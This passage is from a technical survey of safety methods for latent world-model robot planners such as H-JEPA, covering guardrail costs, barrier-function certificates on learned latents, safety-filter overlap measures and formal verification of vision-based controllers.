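In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a co-author of H-JEPA, proposes a general way to keep agents of this kind safe. The agent he describes chooses actions by minimising a cost function on the states its world model predicts. Engineers would hard-wire part of this function, the *intrinsic cost*, so that training can't change it. The intrinsic cost would be high near a fire, for instance, or when the agent wields a dangerous tool. A trainable module called the critic would estimate future intrinsic costs.

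In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) separates the task objective from *guardrail objectives*, which he describes as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, applies the guardrails to the whole predicted trajectory. In symbols, the planner would choose the actions that minimise

C_task(z_H) + C_guard(z_1) + … + C_guard(z_H),

where z_1 to z_H are the predicted latents. In a hierarchy, every level would have guardrails. The planner could also consider several plausible futures and prepare for the worst.

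An explicit cost would fix a weakness of H-JEPA's upper levels, which score only the last predicted latent. H-JEPA's planning objectives reward closeness to goals and subgoals but contain no guardrails. An explicit cost would also help investigators after an accident, because they could check which states the planner had predicted and how it had scored them.

The proposal depends on what the latents contain, because a guardrail for pedestrians can't work at a level whose latents don't represent pedestrians. LeCun describes predictions in a space that "contains information relevant to the task at hand", and his architecture includes a configurator module that directs perception towards this information. The configurator would have to treat information about people as relevant to every task. In H-JEPA, no configurator makes this choice, and what a level keeps depends largely on what it can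 predict.

Retraining the encoder can change the meaning of an immutable cost's inputs, so engineers would have to either freeze the encoder along with the guardrail or recheck the guardrail after each retraining.

Worst-case planning needs a predictor that can produce several possible futures. H-JEPA's predictors give a single forecast and train on squared error, which pulls the forecast toward the average of the possible outcomes. The predicted path could be one that nobody will take, as with MTS3's forecast for a forklift that might turn left or right.

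The planner can also exploit errors in the predictions that the guardrail receives. Li and colleagues measured a similar effect for goal distances on Push-T with a two-level H-JEPA. Gradient search found plans with a median predicted cost of 16.9, while plans from the learned proposal networks had a predicted cost of 73.7 and the expert's own actions had a cost of 215. The much lower predicted costs from gradient search brought no measurable improvement. In 150 trials, it succeeded 42% of the time and the proposal networks 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. If a planner minimised a guardrail cost in the same way, a low score would be weak evidence of safety.

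Critics have also questioned the cost function. The essay *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out that minimising a sum of costs is equivalent to maximising rewards in reinforcement learning. Hard-wiring the function therefore doesn't solve the problem of choosing a reward that covers every case the designers care about. Another essay, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, examines the paper's descriptions of the intrinsic cost and concludes that the proposal leaves the alignment problem open. LeCun suggests, for instance, that an agent could develop empathy if its cost fell when it perceived joy in nearby humans, but someone would have to define joy as a fixed function of learned latents.

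The warehouse example doesn't require specifying human values, only a much narrower safety condition. Engineers could train a classifier to detect unsafe clearances from level-1 latents, as Nakamura and colleagues did for other hazards, and then freeze it. The classifier would make mistakes of its own.

If a guardrail is only one term in the planner's total cost, a large enough reduction in task cost can outweigh it. Suppose passing within a metre of a pedestrian adds 10 to the guardrail cost but reduces task cost by 12 because the route is shorter. The planner will take the shorter route. A higher penalty would change this decision but might not be enough when the detour is longer. For a proof, engineers would have to make the guardrail a constraint, so that the robot rejects every plan with too little predicted clearance and brakes if no acceptable plan remains.

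## Safety certificates computed on a representation that loses information

Rejecting every plan with too little predicted clearance protects people only if the robot always has an acceptable alternative and its latent distinguishes safe clearances from unsafe ones. Barrier functions are the standard way to prove that an acceptable action always exists. In 2025 and 2026, several groups worked out what happens to such a proof when engineers construct it on a latent whose encoder has discarded part of the physical state.

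### How a barrier function works

*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines a safe system as one that never leaves a chosen set of states, whereas a stable system settles at a chosen point. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) describes this set with a function h of the physical state x. The safe states are those with h(x) ≥ 0, and h(x) = 0 marks the boundary. A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts inside it stays inside it.

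Suppose the warehouse robot must stay at least 1 metre from a parked forklift. If s is the distance between them, the engineers can use h = s − 1. They then require that

rate of change of h ≥ −α h,

where α is a positive number of their choice. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 3 m/s from 4 metres away and at 1 m/s from 2 metres away, and it must stop at 1 metre. Since the permitted speed shrinks along with h, h never becomes negative. A larger α lets the robot approach faster and brake later. A heavy robot that can't change speed instantly needs an h that also depends on its speed.

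A function h is a *control barrier function* if in every state the robot has some action that satisfies this inequality. Engineers can check this state by state, without simulating every possible future. A safety filter changes each proposed action just enough to satisfy the inequality.

### The cost of an inaccurate latent model

Finding a barrier function is NP-hard in general, and numerical methods become impractical for systems with many state variables. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked when a barrier function found on a smaller latent still gives a guarantee for the physical system. A controller picks an action based on the latent z = E(x), where E is the encoder, and a latent model predicts how fast and in which direction z will move. A barrier function φ assigns each latent a value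 and satisfies the inequality above on the latent model.

The true latent will not move exactly as the model predicts. The effect on φ depends on three numbers:

- γ is the largest difference between the latent's true velocity and its predicted velocity, over all physical states in the region of interest.
- L is the most that φ can change per unit of distance in latent space.
- α is the rate in the barrier inequality.

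A velocity error of γ can make φ fall faster by at most Lγ. On the physical system, the inequality therefore weakens to

rate of change of φ ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

The right-hand side is zero when φ = −Lγ/α, so φ can't fall below this value if it starts above it. Model error therefore lowers the guaranteed bound on φ by Lγ/α.

Lutkus and colleagues calculated the margin for two simulated vehicles that had to stay at least 4.5 units apart. The filter controlled one vehicle while the other drove straight ahead. A disturbance missing from the latent model could push them toward each other at a speed of up to 1, so γ = 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the filter had to aim for a separation of 5. The disturbance acted throughout the simulation, but the controlled vehicle reached its goal while staying at least 4.5 units from the other.

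The encoder in this example was designed by hand and kept the vehicles' relative position exactly. Computing a certificate is harder when the latents are learned. In a second experiment, the group compressed the four state variables of a *cartpole*, a pole balanced on a moving cart, into two learned numbers. They used a Lyapunov function, which is the counterpart of a barrier function for proving stability. They estimated a model error of only 0.0183 per time step, but this led to a margin of about 3.1, and the whole region covered by the result extended to 6.7 on the same scale. They estimated these values on a grid of sample points and acknowledge that this does not rigorously verify the system.

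### Adding a margin for states that share a latent

The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues also requires that no unsafe state share a latent with a state the barrier classifies as safe. The vehicles' encoder met this condition because all states with the same latent had the same separation. *Latent Safety Filters* examines what a certificate guarantees when safe and unsafe states share a latent.

Let h(x) again measure the true safety of a physical state. For each latent z, the engineers choose a reference state x_z on its fiber. The *fiber defect* is the largest drop in safety from this reference to any other reachable state with the same latent:

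D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)], over reachable states x with E(x) = z.

Suppose a forklift could be anywhere from 3 to 6 metres away without changing the latent. If the reference state has it 5 metres away, the defect is 2 metres, because the forklift could be as close as 3 metres. States that are safer than the reference, or that the robot can never reach, don't count towards the defect.

The engineers must also *calibrate* the barrier, which means ensuring that φ(z) is never higher than h(x_z). If D is the largest defect of any reachable latent, then

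h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

The argument is that model error can't push φ below −Lγ/α, the reference state is at least as safe as φ indicates, and the actual state is at most D less safe than the reference state.

Because this lower bound is negative, it does not yet prove the system is safe. The engineers have to raise the filter's threshold by both margins and check that the barrier inequality still holds at the new boundary. If Lγ/α is 0.25 metres and D is 2 metres, a robot that needs 1 metre of clearance must aim for 3.25 metres in the reference state. A more accurate predictor would reduce only the 0.25 metres. To reduce the 2 metres, the engineers need a better encoder or a controller that keeps the robot out of the worst states.

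### A failure that leaves no trace in the latent

*Latent Safety Filters* proves that sometimes no finite margin is enough, using a system of two variables, x₁ and x₂, whose encoder keeps only x₁. In a version with simple numbers, the controller leaves x₁ at 0, x₂ grows as 0.01eᵗ, and the true safety is h = 1 − x₁ − x₂. The latent barrier is φ = 1 − x₁.

| Time (seconds) | Hidden x₂ | Latent barrier φ | True safety h |
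|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 1 | −0.48 |
| 6 | 4.03 | 1 | −3.03 |

The system becomes unsafe after ln 100 ≈ 4.6 seconds. Since x₂ has no effect on x₁, the latent model predicts every latent perfectly, and γ is zero.

If x₂ starts at exactly 0 instead, it stays there and the system is safe forever. The latents and actions are the same in both runs, so a monitor that receives only these cannot tell the runs apart, even if it stores the entire history. A different barrier function wouldn't help, because a certificate's value at latent 0 cannot exceed the safety of any reachable state on the fiber, and that safety has no lower bound.

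The proof relies on x₂ being hidden, unstable and able to reduce safety without limit. Changing any one of these properties makes a certificate possible:

- If x₂ slightly affected the motion of x₁, engineers could infer it from the latents. With an effect of 0.01·x₂, however, they would have to multiply the measured motion by 100, along with any noise in it.
- If x₂ decayed over time, it would stay within a bounded range, and the defect would be finite.
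- If safety were 1 − x₁ − tanh(x₂), the hidden variable could reduce it by at most 1. The function φ = −x₁ would then be a valid certificate, but it would approve only states with x₁ ≤ 0.

The last case is the most relevant to the warehouse. A separation can't be negative, so h = s − 1 can't fall below −1, and the impossibility result doesn't apply. This lower bound guarantees that a certificate exists, but not that it lets the robot move. For example, the constant function φ = −1 is formally a certificate, but it classifies no latent as safe.

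### Which losses are harmless

Control theorists call a system *detectable* if any part of its state that can't be inferred from its measurements decays to zero on its own. A safety certificate requires less than this, because the encoder can drop an unstable variable as long as safety doesn't depend on it.

*Latent Safety Filters* calls this weaker condition *safety-detectability*. For linear systems with a linear safety function, under some boundedness and technical conditions, the paper proves that every calibrated barrier transfers to the physical system with a finite margin if the condition holds, and that no continuous certificate exists if it fails. Engineers can test the condition with linear algebra before they train a controller. For nonlinear systems, the paper proves that the defect is finite if the hidden variables contract, meaning that differences between them shrink at a steady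 rate.

A finite margin can still be too large. The paper describes a similar two-variable system in which the hidden variable's decay rate was varied. The latent barrier stayed at 0.5 at every rate, but at rates between 0 and 0.5 the hidden variable settled at a value that made the system unsafe.

The paper also examines a simulated cartpole whose track extends 2 metres to either side of the centre. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity loses the cart's position. In two runs, the pole moved identically but the cart started at different positions and speeds. The cart left the track at opposite ends, after 1.8 and 9.0 seconds.

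The next experiment tested learned encoders that compressed the cartpole's four state variables into two numbers. Thirty were trained to predict latents and imitate an expert controller. Another thirty were also trained to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent, which reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03, or from about 1.6 metres of cart position to 6 centimetres. With α = 4, the estimated margins allowed a non-empty safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the position requirement and for none of the 29 usable encoders trained without it.

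The latent model's prediction error did not reveal this difference. It was slightly higher on average for the encoders trained to retain position, so an engineer who chose an encoder by prediction error could easily have picked one whose safety bound was worthless.

The cart stayed on the track in testing with 59 of the 60 encoders, so the comparison concerns what engineers can prove. The estimates depend on the sampled states and on α. With α = 1, only 3 of the 30 position-trained encoders left any room for a safe region. All the encoders received the true physical state, whereas a robot's encoder usually has to work from images.

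### How prediction training can discard unstable motion

A hidden unstable variable can rule out a certificate, so it matters whether training preserves such variables. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) show in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that the standard JEPA losses do not ensure this. They prove that a controller that receives only latents can stabilise a linear system exactly when the system is detectable from those latents. They then construct systems for which an encoder can discard every unstable direction and still minimise both the prediction loss and SIGReg, the regulariser that H-JEPA uses.

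In this construction, the unstable variables don't affect the stable ones, so an encoder that keeps only the stable variables can predict its next latent perfectly. Rescaling these variables gives the latents the Gaussian distribution that SIGReg favors. Training could therefore end with such an encoder, though the construction doesn't show that it usually does.

In a test with cartpole images, Toso and colleagues computed a simple feedback controller from each trained model's behaviour near the balance point. The controller computed from a model trained on next-step prediction and SIGReg failed in all ten trials. Planners that used the same model to search for actions succeeded in nine or ten trials out of ten, so the encoder had kept enough information to balance the pole, but the model's dynamics near the balance point were too inaccurate for the feedback controller.

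Their remedy is a stronger form of the inverse-dynamics loss that Zhang and colleagues used with H-JEPA. A network has to reconstruct all the actions between two moments from the latents at those moments. They prove that, for linear systems with sufficiently varied training actions, perfect reconstruction forces the encoder to keep every direction that the actions can influence between those moments. With this loss, the cartpole controller succeeded in all ten trials, and a simulated two-legged walker covered 9.15 metres on average, compared with at most 0.66 metres for models trained with SIGReg.

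With this loss, as with the simpler one, the latent may omit hazards that the robot can't influence. Mootz and colleagues used this loss to train the same kind of world model to steer a ball through a maze with a block at a random position. The block was visible in the camera images, but moving it barely changed the latent.

### Measuring how much a filter must refuse

Measuring the fiber defect requires the true physical state and a numerical safety function, but engineers often have only logged actions, labeled by whether they turned out safe or hazardous. Mootz and colleagues designed a measure called the *overlap* for such data.

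Continuous latents almost never repeat exactly, so the first step is to group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. If a log has 1,000 safe transitions and 400 of them are in cells with at least one hazard, the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the logged hazards must refuse all of those cells, and therefore at least 400 safe transitions. It refuses exactly 400 if it accepts every other cell. Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is the minimum share of safe transitions such a filter must refuse, for any log and any choice of cells.

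They used the measure to compare three ways of building a filter for the maze. The first trains a classifier on the planner's existing latent. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training, so the planner and the filter share one latent. The third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. They calibrated all three filters to miss at most 2% of hazards.

| | Planner's latent | Labels added to world model | Separate safety encoder |
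|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, as intended. But the filter on the planner's latent missed 15.3% of hazards caused by the block. It still met the overall target because most hazards in the data involved walls, which it could avoid using the ball's position. A warehouse filter could similarly meet a 2% target by recognising shelves reliably and people poorly, so engineers would need to calibrate separately for hazards that involve people.

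Mootz and colleagues confirmed the cause directly, using 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The planner-latent filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder was correct on both scenes in 86% of pairs.

The refusal rates depend on more than the latent. A classifier given the full simulator state, which contains everything relevant, refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The overlap also depends on cell size. Doubling the number of latent cells reduced it to 84–86% for the planner's latent and 37% for the separate encoder, so the planner's latent still had the higher overlap.

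The results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration data consisted of random actions, so the 2% bound does not cover the actions that a planner proposes. The separate encoder's filter also let 6% of episodes end in wall contact, compared with at most 1% for the other two filters, which often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

### When the sensors miss the hazard

A separate encoder can recover the block because the camera recorded it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies hazards that the camera does not reveal. In an *estimation gap*, the observations don't show whether the system is currently unsafe. In a *prediction gap*, the observations show a failure once it happens but don't contain enough information to predict it.

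In an experiment on an estimation gap, a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The safety filter, a learned reachability filter, had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both an ordinary and an infrared camera, but in only 3 of 20 when it had just the ordinary camera.

Kim and colleagues estimated that the output of the encoder using the ordinary camera removed 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label, compared with 85% for the encoder using both cameras. A simple classifier was 87% accurate with the ordinary camera and 98% accurate with both. Its accuracy made the ordinary camera look much better than the 22% estimate did, because most of the images were safe and guessing "safe" was usually right.

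They then trained a model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones, so that the robot wouldn't need an infrared camera during operation. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its encoder's output removed only 15% of the uncertainty. The training seems to have helped the filter learn that lifting the pan reduces the danger, even though it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was. It intervened earlier than the filter that used both cameras, and at less consistent temperatures.

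To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model with a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

Kim and colleagues next used conformal calibration to set each filter's threshold for a target spill rate of 12%. Each filter then allowed spills in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed it in 9 of 50 trials and the filter with touch in 30 of 50. Calibration made the camera-only filter safer mainly because the filter then refused most pours, including harmless ones. With only 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the spill rate runs from 6% to 27%.

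Estimates of how much information is missing don't show how the missing quantity will behave. A temperature that settles below the limit and one that keeps rising may be equally hard to infer from an image, but only the second leads to a failure.

### What longer strides could do to the fibers

None of these studies tested a hierarchy with several timescales, and nobody appears to have measured the fiber defect or the overlap at a higher level of such a hierarchy. Applying their results to coarse latents is therefore an inference.

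If each higher-level latent in H-JEPA depends on a single latent from the level below, fibers can only stay the same or grow from one level to the next. For a fixed set of reachable states, the least safe state on a fiber then cannot become any safer, so no top-level certificate can guarantee a state more safety than the best level-1 certificate. Zhang and colleagues also allow an encoder to combine several lower-level latents, which could reveal a speed that a single latent doesn't show. The argument would then no longer hold.

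A larger fiber matters only if the states on it differ in safety. H-JEPA's probing results suggest that longer strides make this more likely. Suppose the fine latent locates a pedestrian to within 0.4 metres, while the coarse latent shows only that they are somewhere in a 10-metre stretch of aisle. The separation changes by at most 1 metre for each metre the pedestrian moves, so the defect is at most 0.4 metres at the fine level but could reach 10 metres at the coarse one.

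Lutkus and colleagues also proved their result for models that move in discrete steps, where γ is the error per step and α is the largest fraction of the barrier's value that can be lost in one step. With L = 1, an error of half a metre per 2-second stride and α = 0.5, the model margin is 1 metre. Adding 1 metre of required clearance and 3.5 metres to cover the time between predictions gives a total of 5.5 metres. The robot would have to stay that far from the whole 10-metre stretch where the pedestrian could be.

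HWM's two levels share an encoder, so they have the same fibers. For a given set of reachable states, a longer stride therefore affects the prediction error γ but not the defect.

A coarse latent can drop some details without causing a problem. A walking robot's leg positions are unstable without control, but the fine level can keep correcting them. If it makes differences in leg position shrink at a steady rate, the result for contracting hidden variables suggests a finite defect at the coarse level. As with Director's worker, the proof would then depend on the fine controller and might not hold after that controller is retrained. This argument doesn't apply to pedestrians, because the fine level can't control where they walk.

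The inverse-dynamics remedy also becomes harder to apply over long strides. In the linear theory of Toso and colleagues, perfect reconstruction is possible only if the number of action values doesn't exceed the size of the latent or the number of physical state variables. A robot with two motor commands per step has 80 action values over a 40-step stride. If it has fewer than 80 state variables, no encoder can meet the theorem's condition, although the loss may still help in practice.

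Engineers could estimate how much safety information the coarse levels lose by computing the overlap at every level of a trained H-JEPA. They would need to encode the same logged transitions at each level, with the same number of cells, the same action bins and the same safety labels. If they labelled each level's transitions over its own stride, the longer strides would contain more hazards, and the overlap could rise even if the latent had lost no information.

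## Verifying learned world models that predict one step at a time

The most complete safety proofs for camera-based controllers cover systems with two to four state variables and known equations of motion. In these proofs, the only learned model of the surroundings is the camera model. When the dynamics are learned too, researchers have so far reported either statistical guarantees with strong assumptions or measured success rates.

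### Replacing the camera with a network

Consider a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart using only camera images. The physical state s determines the image P(s), the controller C turns the image into an action, and the equations of motion f give the next state:

s_(t+1) = f(s_t, C(P(s_t))).

A verifier has formulas for f and C but not for the camera P. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a small neural network, called a Deterministic World Model (DWM), that draws a 96 × 96 greyscale image from the state. The DWM works in the opposite direction from the encoders in HWM and H-JEPA, which turn images into latents, and it doesn't predict motion. Since the state stays in physical units, engineers can write down the unsafe set directly, and that set keeps its meaning when they retrain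 the network.

The verifier computes the reachable set one step at a time. It starts from a small box of states and calculates a range for every pixel, then a range of actions, then a set that contains every possible next state. The linear layers add no error. The other layers contain nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. The verifier encloses each of these functions between straight lines, which makes the computed set larger than the true one, and the excess carries over into the next step.

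Earlier researchers used a generative adversarial network (GAN) as the camera model. A GAN generates its image from the state and random latent variables. These variables correspond to no physical quantity, so nobody can say what range of values a proof should cover. A wide range makes every pixel uncertain, and the reachable sets grow quickly. The DWM has no such variables. In the current version of their paper, Geng and colleagues compared the two models on four simulated systems, using the same starting boxes and verifier. With the DWM, the reachable sets were 2.0 to 637 times smaller. The verifier's intervals for robustness, which measures how clearly a trajectory satisfies or violates the specification, were 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

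If a reachable set contains both acceptable and unacceptable states, the verifier can't decide the case, so it splits the starting box and tries again. In a version of the cartpole with four uncertain state variables, halving all four at once creates 16 new boxes. After 800 seconds, this method had left 21.88% of the starting set unresolved. A new rule, which splits the variable that most affects the controller's later actions, left 8.18%. Both figures come from the DWM, so the improvement is due to the splitting rule, not to removing latent variables. The best of the other rules left 17.94%. On a braking system with four variables, the new rule still left 55.55% unresolved.

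The new rule helped because some variables matter only later. A single image doesn't show the cart's velocity, but the velocity affects the next image. The new rule split on velocity in 34% of its splits, compared with 6% for a rule based only on the specification, which left 63% of the cartpole's starting set unresolved.

### Transferring the proof to the original system

In the current version, the certificates apply only to the system with drawn images, and Geng and colleagues leave the transfer to the real system for future work. An earlier version attempted the transfer with conformal calibration, using a simulator with its own rendered images as the "real" system. The researchers ran this simulator and the DWM system from the same random starting states and recorded the largest gap between each pair of trajectories. They then calculated a bound Δ that the gap for a new pair should stay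 within with 95% probability, and added Δ to the verifier's final reachable set.

For the cartpole, the margin Δ was 0.093 radians (5.3°) with the DWM and 1.472 radians (84°) with the GAN. The specification required the pole to be within 12° of vertical after 20 steps, so the verifier had to show that the pole was within 6.7° in the DWM system. The GAN's margin exceeds the 12° limit, so no starting state could have satisfied the tightened specification.

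The table shows how much the margin reduced certification on three systems. Each percentage is the share of successful starting cells that the verifier could certify.

| | Cartpole | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ with the DWM | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Certified without the margin | 85% | 96% | 93% |
| Certified with the margin | 13% | 94% | 65% |

Geng and colleagues attribute the large drop for the cartpole to its sensitivity, since small errors in the state grow quickly.

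The 95% guarantee applies to a random start from the whole starting set, not to each cell within it. The cartpole's starting set had 3,600 cells. If starts are uniformly random, every trajectory from 180 of those cells (5%) could exceed the bound without violating the guarantee. For a warehouse robot, the failing cells could be the ones closest to a blind corner.

### Variation in lighting and weather

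In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) object that a deterministic model produces one image per state and so leaves out the variation that makes vision hard to verify. An obstacle 20 metres away looks different at noon and at dusk, so a controller that misjudges the distance at dusk could still pass verification if the model produces only the noon image.

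Their own camera model has a latent variable with a physical meaning. In their colour driving experiment, it is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°, so an engineer can say exactly which conditions the proof covers. The verifier lets the altitude take any value at every step, which is more cautious than necessary because the altitude barely changes during a 12-second drive.

In the experiment, a simulated car must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the distance, up to 60 metres, and the speed, up to 30 m/s. Akinwande and colleagues divided these ranges into 10,000 cells and followed each one for up to 238 steps, at 20 steps per second. In 550 GPU-hours, their procedure proved that the car always stops in time from 4,677 cells and found crashes from another 3,498. It left 1,825 unresolved, almost all because it had not yet analysed them. They estimate that the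 whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. On an older greyscale version that uses a GAN, the procedure resolved all 10,000 cells in 1,043 GPU-hours, including the 38% that a previous verifier had left unresolved.

The networks in these proofs are tiny. The colour camera model has 28,591 parameters and generates images of 32 × 32 pixels, while even the small planner LeWM has 18 million.

The type of network also affects how many cells the procedure can verify. With a convolutional network estimating the distance, it verified 120 cells in 10 GPU-hours. With a larger network built from attention layers, the main component of transformers, it verified only 10. But the larger network's estimates were more than twice as accurate, so choosing a controller that is easy to verify could mean accepting less accurate distance estimates.

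These proofs also concern the surrogate system. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their camera models for driving on simulated images, and they say no formal guarantee relates the model to the camera it replaces. They also don't claim that their bounds account for rounding errors in the software library that computes the bounds.

### A safety value learned by a network

The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues doesn't require known equations of motion. Its encoder, predictor and failure classifier are all neural networks, and so is the function that decides when to intervene. This function, V, is meant to give the worst safety score that the robot will meet from a latent z if it acts as safely as possible:

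V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(F(z, a)) }.

Here ℓ is the classifier's score, which is negative for a failure, and F is the predictor. Suppose F is deterministic and the equation holds exactly for every latent. If V(z) is at least 0, the current latent is not a failure, and some action leads to another latent where V is at least 0. The same argument applies to that latent, so the robot can avoid failure indefinitely in the model.

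Solving the equation exactly is infeasible for latents with hundreds of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make its two sides approximately equal on sampled latents. The small errors that remain can add up over many steps. Their filter for a real robot arm ran 15 times per second and intervened when V fell to 0.3. If V can end each step 0.01 lower than the equation allows, it could fall from 0.3 to 0 in 30 steps, or 2 seconds, even under the best available actions.

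The training method also discounts the future, replacing the right-hand side with

(1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(F(z, a)) }.

Discounting makes training converge, but even an exact solution can overestimate safety. Suppose ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure, when it becomes −1 and stays there. The discounted value k steps before the failure is 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, this is positive whenever the failure is at least 69 steps away, even though no action can prevent it, so V turns negative only after the robot has lost its chance to avoid the failure.

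The filter worked well on a simple driving task with a known exact solution. The learned safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a perfect controller can avoid it. On the real arm, the filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 trials to 4 of 15 with a bag of Skittles. When the researchers switched to M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, it failed to prevent spills. Nakamura and colleagues write that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances", so these are measured success rates and not a proof.

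### Error bounds inside the planner

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee for a planner whose world model is entirely learned. Its method, SLS², combines a compact latent and its most recent change to give the planner information about speed. In the three tasks with safety constraints, this combined state has 10 or 24 numbers.

SLS² works in three stages:

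1. A network learns the typical shape of the prediction errors for each latent and action, as an ellipsoid. Conformal calibration on held-out transitions then sets the ellipsoids' size so that they contain a new error with a chosen probability.
2. The planner chooses a sequence of actions and a feedback rule that corrects deviations from the plan. It calculates a tube around the planned latents that contains every deviation that errors of the calibrated size could cause.
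3. It accepts only plans whose whole tube stays among latents that a classifier scores as safe, and within the region where most of the calibration data lie.

The feedback rule limits how much errors compound. If it reduces the per-step error multiplier from 1.1 to 0.9, the earlier 16-step bound falls from 36ε to 8ε.

The theorem states that the latents stay inside the tube for all T steps of the plan with probability at least 1 − δ. Each step gets an equal share, δ/T, of the allowed failure probability. If δ = 5% and T = 15, each error bound can fail with probability at most 1/300, which requires at least 299 calibration cases.

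This theorem assumes, among other things, that errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by calibrating on varied, randomized runs. But the planner selects its own actions, and Hi-LeWM showed how badly errors on selected actions can differ from errors on recorded ones. Keeping the tube near the calibration data reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

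The theorem also assumes that the error ellipsoids calculated along the plan are large enough for the latents the robot actually reaches. The tube comes from a linear approximation of the predictor around the plan, and the theorem includes no term for the linearization error, which grows as the robot deviates from the plan.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only latents, and a classifier has to link them to physical safety. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier separately on images of constraint violations, and the theorem's failure probability does not include the classifier's mistakes. That probability also applies to a single plan, while the robot replans as it goes. With a failure probability of 1/300 per step, a run of 100 steps has up to a 33% chance of at least one error outside its bound, although not every such error would cause an accident.

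The experiments used a two-joint arm with a limit on one joint's angle (Reacher), an arm that had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres (Cube), and two arms that had to move a rope around an obstacle (Rope). Each task had about 35 simulated trials. The table gives the share of trials without a safety violation.

| Task | SLS² | Same planner without tubes (best version) | Latent reachability filter | No safety constraints |
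|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 78% | 37% | 54% |

The comparison with the planner without tubes is the most informative because it shows that allowing for model error made a large difference on two of the tasks. The filter, which follows the method of Nakamura and colleagues, did worse on the rope task than a planner with no safety constraints. It had probably learned a poor safety value there, and a better-trained filter might score higher. The perfect scores are also uncertain, since 35 trials without a violation only show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 8%.

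SLS² took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds to plan each step, while the cube and rope recordings ran at 20 steps per second, or 0.05 seconds per step. This delay doesn't matter in a simulator that can pause during planning, but it does on a moving machine such as a forklift. Nath and colleagues also tested their world model on a pair of physical robot arms, but without the planner's safety constraints.

### How a longer stride would affect a verifier

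All of these methods use models that predict one step at a time, so they provide only indirect evidence about multi-timescale models. A coarse predictor would change the verifier's task in several ways, some of them helpful.

The most obvious benefit of predicting many steps at once is that the verifier would have to enclose the reachable set less often. Suppose the set is a square that rotates by 45° at each step, and the verifier encloses the result in an upright box. Each enclosure makes the computed set √2 times as wide. After 16 steps the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 256 times as wide. A predictor that covered all 16 steps at once would avoid this growth. The benefit would be smaller for verifiers that use more flexible shapes, such as the one in the earlier version of Geng and colleagues' paper, because these shapes can rotate with the set.

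A longer stride doesn't remove the error from enclosing curved functions between straight lines. Take a function of one variable whose slope is at most L and whose second derivative, a measure of curvature, is at most M. Applying it n times gives a function whose second derivative can be as large as

M L^(n−1) (1 + L + … + L^(n−1)).

For 16 steps, this is 16M when L = 1 and about 150M when L = 1.1. A single pair of linear bounds for the whole stride can therefore be as loose as the 16 one-step bounds combined. A coarse latent that leaves out fast-changing detail, as H-JEPA's upper levels do, might behave more smoothly than this, but it could also leave out details that matter for safety, such as a pedestrian.

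Akinwande and colleagues tried bounding several steps at once by joining copies of the one-step system into one long function, but only on cells that simpler analyses had not settled. With up to an hour allowed for each cell, this method settled 3 cells on the greyscale task, and it has settled none so far on the colour task. They don't yet know why it helped so little. A backward analysis, which works out which states can lead to a crash, settled the other 3,774 cells on the greyscale task. The multi-step method's poor results are weak evidence against coarse predictors, because a trained coarse predictor would be one network instead of a long chain of networks.

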